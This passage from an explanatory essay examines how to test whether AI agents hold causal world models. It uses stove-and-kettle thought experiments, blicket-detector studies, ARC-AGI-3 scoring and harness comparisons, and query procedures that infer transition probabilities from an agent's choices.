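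| The same change without notice, first attempt | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 | Does not act |
| Question: how likely is the lamp to glow if somebody lights the burner with a match? (Correct: 0.9 / 0.5) | No answer | Same answer for both | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Tester hands over the controls and says "keep the water cold" | Turns the knob | Leaves everything off | Leaves everything off | Turns the knob, as people did in the recordings |

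The new goal exposes the memorised policy but does not separate the planner from the causally informed agent. The announced change separates them if the tester uses both kitchens, because the planner makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one.

Testers need far fewer attempts if they watch which device the robot picks instead of counting successes. A tester who sees only whether the water gets hot needs about 50 attempts in kitchen B to tell a success rate of 0.3 from 0.1 with less than a 5% chance of error either way. A tester who sees which device the robot picks needs one attempt in each kitchen, if the robot never acts at random. A robot that chose between the two devices at random would pick the right one in both kitchens a quarter of the time, so the tester should also try other changes.

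An unannounced change also tests how well a system detects changes. On the first attempt, turning the knob is the best choice even for an agent that understands stoves. Suppose the causally informed agent in kitchen B initially gives a probability of 0.01 that the bulb is missing. A working lamp would glow half the time, so each turn of the knob without a glow doubles the odds that the bulb is missing. After seven such turns the probability is 0.56, and the kettle becomes the better choice. A planner that keeps learning would also give up on the stove eventually, because the burner rarely lights. The difference in performance between the announced and unannounced versions therefore measures the ability to detect changes, which a tester could otherwise mistake for causal knowledge.

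The question about the match requires no action, so a system without goals can answer it. The predictor gets it wrong in kitchen B because it treats an intervention as an observation.

Testing one new goal is not enough, because a robot could have memorised a second routine for the kettle, or it could know which device is better without knowing any probabilities. The theorem on goals requires competence at many multi-step goals. The choice of goals also limits what a test can reveal. Nayebi (2026) says in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that the goals never test. Real systems may also combine the four types, for example with a memorised routine for the stove and good causal knowledge of the kettle.

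### Experiments that cover part of the design

*Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) tests language models on simple grid worlds in two roles: predicting what an action will do, and choosing the actions. If a model predicts well but acts badly in the same grid, the cause is probably not a lack of information about the grid. The paper also considers grids with a key to collect and grids with "sticky" actions, which make the outcome of a move less certain.

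*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) separates learning the rules of an environment from using them. A language model turns rules written in ordinary language into a program that simulates the environment, and other agents can use this program to plan. Language models also play in the same environment turn by turn, choosing each action based on a description of the current state. An error in the program would point to a misunderstanding of the rules. If the program is right but the model plays badly, the model may be unable to keep track of the state over many turns. According to the paper, the comparison does not prove that agents with world models always do better.

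Another approach is to supply the knowledge that an agent may lack. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents given the true causal structure, agents that use a structure recovered from interventions, and agents that predict from observed sequences alone. If an agent improves when given the true structure, a lack of causal information was holding it back. If it doesn't improve, it may already have had the information or may be unable to use it. The paper therefore treats the agent with the true structure as a reference, not an upper limit on success.

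None of these designs varies all three factors (the goal, the mechanism and the need to act independently) in the same environment. They can identify a particular weakness, but they can't show whether a system that passes one test would also pass the others.

### Blicket detectors

Psychologists have long used a simple machine called a blicket detector to study how people discover causes. It lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the subject has to find out which objects these are. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a standard version with four objects, two of them blickets. Either blicket is enough to switch on the machine under the disjunctive ("or") rule, while the conjunctive ("and") rule requires both.

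Suppose the objects are a cube, a ball, a cone and a ring. There are six possible pairs of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 12 possibilities. Three tests with a yes-or-no result can distinguish at most eight, so no method is certain to succeed in three, but four well-chosen tests are always enough. A good experimenter starts by testing two objects together, because the machine lights up in half of the 12 cases.

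The choice of task matters as much here as in the kitchens. A subject asked to make the machine go can put all four objects on it, which works under either rule, without knowing the rule or which objects are blickets. To do it with as few objects as possible, the subject has to know both. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) lists three measures that researchers have used over two decades: whether subjects can say which objects are blickets, whether they can make the machine go or stop, and how they explore. Researchers can therefore use the detector to measure knowledge separately from action, although they designed most studies to examine learning.

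Children do well at this. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children explored about as much under both rules, averaging 12.45 actions under "and" and 12.39 under "or". Placing an object, removing one and pressing the button that checks the machine each count as an action, according to *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), so these averages are not counts of separate tests. Only some of the children had first seen examples from which they could infer that one detector followed "and" and another "or". Comparing the two groups lets researchers separate knowing which kinds of rule are possible from finding out which rule applies.

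Adults often do worse than children under the "and" rule because they tend to assume "or". But the earlier experiments showed adults a fixed set of evidence. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) let adults choose their own tests on a similar machine, the "nexiom detector", designed to make them rely less on their knowledge of familiar tasks. These adults did well under the "and" rule, using relatively few but highly informative tests. The failures in the earlier experiments were therefore at least partly due to how the evidence was presented.

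Language models share the bias of adults who only watch, but they have not gained as much as adults from choosing their own tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes 2025 experiments in which language-model agents reliably identified "or" rules and failed on "and" rules, a pattern closer to adults' than to young children's. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and they trailed the best human explorers under the "and" rule.

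The bias can survive exploration. Suppose the cube and the ball are the blickets and the rule is "and". A subject who puts both on the machine sees it light up and concludes that either one alone would light it. If the subject then adds the cone, the machine lights up again, as it would under "or". Only a test that could prove the subject wrong, such as placing the cube alone on the machine, reveals the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* studies this tendency to seek confirmation in language models. In its version of the task, the model must name both the blickets and the rule, so it can't pass by giving the right objects with the wrong rule.

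Blicket experiments show more clearly than most tests whether a subject's failure comes from its evidence or its reasoning, since a researcher can give one subject's evidence to another. They barely test robustness if the machine's rule never changes. A researcher could test it by switching the rule halfway through, with or without telling the subject.

### ARC-AGI-3: discovering the rules and the goal at once

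ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to François Chollet's ARC puzzles, tests far more of general intelligence at once than a blicket detector does. *Schema* (2026) describes its games as pictures on a 64-by-64 grid. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. The agent receives no instructions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the agent has to discover what its actions do, what it controls on the screen and what counts as winning. Later levels of a game recombine the rules in harder puzzles.

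The scoring compares the agent with people who play a game for the first time. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the upper median of the best human action counts. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level. *Schema* adds that later levels count for more, and that the overall score is the average over games.

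Every action counts towards the score, whether the agent uses it to explore or to carry out a plan, but thinking does not. An agent with a good model of the game can therefore test many plans in that model without lowering its score. This favours agents that learn a predictive model from few actions over those that succeed by trial and error. The July 2025 preview put less weight on the number of actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six preview games in which agents were ranked by levels completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. Under the present formula, an agent that takes 1,000 actions where a person needs 10 scores 0.01%.

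*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in the preview, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, achieved 12.58% action efficiency. More than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 preview games, and most of them were successful. Because both the games and the scoring have since changed, the 12.58% figure is not a baseline for later scores.

When the full test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models almost none. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper gives a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, on a page named after the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported two scores for the same model on the same day:

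| Set-up | Score of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for all providers | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and manages the record of what has happened. The foundation compares models by their Standard scores, so 62.7% is the score to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation says it is not claiming that the model is AGI.

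The model was the same in both harnesses, so the gap of 37 percentage points must come from what surrounds the model, presumably the way the system keeps and retrieves its history. A low score on the Standard harness can therefore reflect poor record-keeping in a system that could have worked out the game. The gap is also a reason to attribute a score to the whole system and not to the network alone.

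Even on one harness, agents that behave very differently can get the same score. An agent that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline scores about 63%, as does one that matches the baseline in 63% of the games and completes no level in the others. These agents differ greatly in robustness, which the score alone doesn't show.

The ARC Prize Foundation intended ARC-AGI-3 to test several abilities together, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists as exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. To score well, an agent must learn the effects of its actions, cope with games it has never seen, and find and pursue a goal. A score is therefore good evidence about the three capacities combined but poor evidence about any one of them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the results depend on perception rather than planning. If so, some low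 scores show only that a model has trouble reading the grid.

A high score also does not show that an agent has a full causal model. Suppose that whenever the agent steps on a tile, a door opens and a light comes on at the same moment. The agent can win without knowing whether the tile opens the door directly or through the light. It needs to know this only if a later level removes the light.

Testers could separate the capacities by revealing one piece of hidden information at a time. Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions and an agent takes 20, for a score of 25%. If it takes 12 when told the goal, its score rises to 69%, and it probably spent about eight actions finding the goal in the first test. If it still takes 20, its difficulty is with something else, perhaps the rules or the planning. Another test could keep the goal and change one rule between levels. Researchers outside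 the foundation would have to use the 25 public games, which have 183 levels, because the other games are not generally available for academic use. Developers may have trained their systems on the public games, so good results on them would be less convincing.

### Inferring a model from an agent's choices

The proofs about world models contain procedures that could serve as tests. In Richens and colleagues' procedure, the tester finds the number k at which the robot switches between aiming for "at most k" successes and aiming for "more than k", and infers from k how often the burner lights.

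The number of queries needed depends mainly on the number of states. Richens and colleagues tried their procedure in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. For each probability, the tester looks for the number of tries at which the choice changes. With up to 100 tries in each goal, checking every number in turn could take 200,000 queries. Richens and colleagues point out that repeatedly halving the range takes only seven queries for each probability, or 14,000 in all, which a program could easily do. But an environment with ten two-valued variables has 1,024 states, and with five actions it would take about 37 million queries. For most real environments, a tester could examine only a small selection of transitions.

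*World Models in Pieces* shows how such a selection might work. It also proves that a complete guarantee would be unrealistic, since any agent of a certain simple kind that is less than optimal falls below every fixed success ratio if the goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that does 1% worse than the best at every sub-goal has only half the best success rate after 69 of them. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time. If the agent's failure rate on the relevant goals is at most δ (and below 0.5), the error in the recovered probability P is at most

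1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

where n is the goal depth. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.007, compared with 0.065 for the original bound.

In a simulated maze with 625 states, the procedure marked some transitions as reliable. When the agent had to reach a key and a door at such places, it usually took a nearly optimal route to both. When it had to reach a pen and a sheet of paper at places that had failed the test, it moved erratically and often went in circles. This result is useful because it connects the test to success at a longer task.

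However, the procedure is seriously limited because the tester must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes. A transition passes only if the range implied by the agent's choices contains this value, which helps explain why the recovered probabilities are more accurate for transitions that pass. The method suits an audit in a simulator whose rules the tester knows, but it can't be used to learn the rules of an unknown environment from the agent. A failure is also ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges, because the agent may have a bad model or plan badly with a good one.

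Agents that act partly at random need a different calculation. Nayebi's method, for n tries, estimates the probability as

P̂ = (Σ (1 − q_k) − ½) / n,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n and q_k is the probability that the agent chooses "at most k". Suppose that in ten tries the robot always chooses "more than k" up to k = 5, does so 60% of the time at k = 6 and 40% at k = 7, and never does so after that. The estimate is then (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. The tester has to repeat each question to estimate how often the robot makes each choice, which adds to the cost.

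The advantage is that Nayebi needs only low average regret over the test goals, not a limit on the worst failure. But even a perfect result would leave some questions open, because Nayebi proves that exact knowledge of what each action does generally doesn't settle counterfactuals, such as whether the burner would have lit if the robot had turned the other knob.

The procedure for recovering a full causal model from an agent's responses to changes is further from practical use. If the agent never acts at random, about ten queries are enough to locate one switching point to within a thousandth. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes unlimited exact queries, and it lists recovering the causal model from the agent's behaviour as an open problem. The tester must also know what the agent is trying to do. A robot that turns the left knob may want a flame and believe the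 left knob works better, or it may want to avoid a flame and believe the reverse.

### Could the procedures test language models?

Language models have some advantages as test subjects, because a tester can describe goals and changes in words, reset the model after every query, and stop it after the first action. But the theorem on goals assumes that the agent is already competent, while a language model in a new game first has to explore. The tester would have to let it explore, save its record of the game, and start every query from that record.

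The model might also know how often the burner lights and still misjudge the odds of seven successes in ten. One control would be to tell the model in advance that a burner lights with probability 0.7 and offer it the same choices. If it switches at the right number in the control but the wrong number on the real stove, it probably doesn't know how often the real burner lights. If it fails both times, the test reveals little about its knowledge. Cifuentes reduces the demands by using goals with only two alternative sequences, but the model still has to compare very small probabilities. A model may also decide an odd bet isn't worth much effort, so low goal-directedness could look like ignorance.

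Nobody seems to have published a trial of these query procedures on a language-model agent. Richens and colleagues used simulated agents that planned with a learned model, and so did *World Models in Pieces*. Richens and colleagues suggest that the procedures could be tried on some existing agents that can follow new goals written in the same formal language as the test goals. Using such agents would avoid the problem of wording.

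The nearest work with a language model is *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a partial world model can be recovered from an agent that is competent at most tasks involving the actions available to it. If the agent comes within 0.1 of the best success probability in 95% of tasks with up to 100 steps, the paper's formula gives at most a 3% chance that a recovered probability is wrong by more than about 0.105. The proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that is wrong about one object, such as a knob, will probably fail at many tasks that involve it.

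Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model suggest sensible actions for a simulated robot arm that moves blocks on a table, and then asked it what each action would lead to. Another program used these predictions to search for a plan. With three blocks, it found a rewarding plan after 2.75 simulations on average, whereas a search over all actions found none in the four simulations it was allowed. These results, averaged over only four runs, support the practical use of a language model as a predictor, but they do not test the theorem. Such a test would give the model control of the arm, offer it pairs of tasks, and infer from its choices what it expects the blocks to do, instead of asking it.
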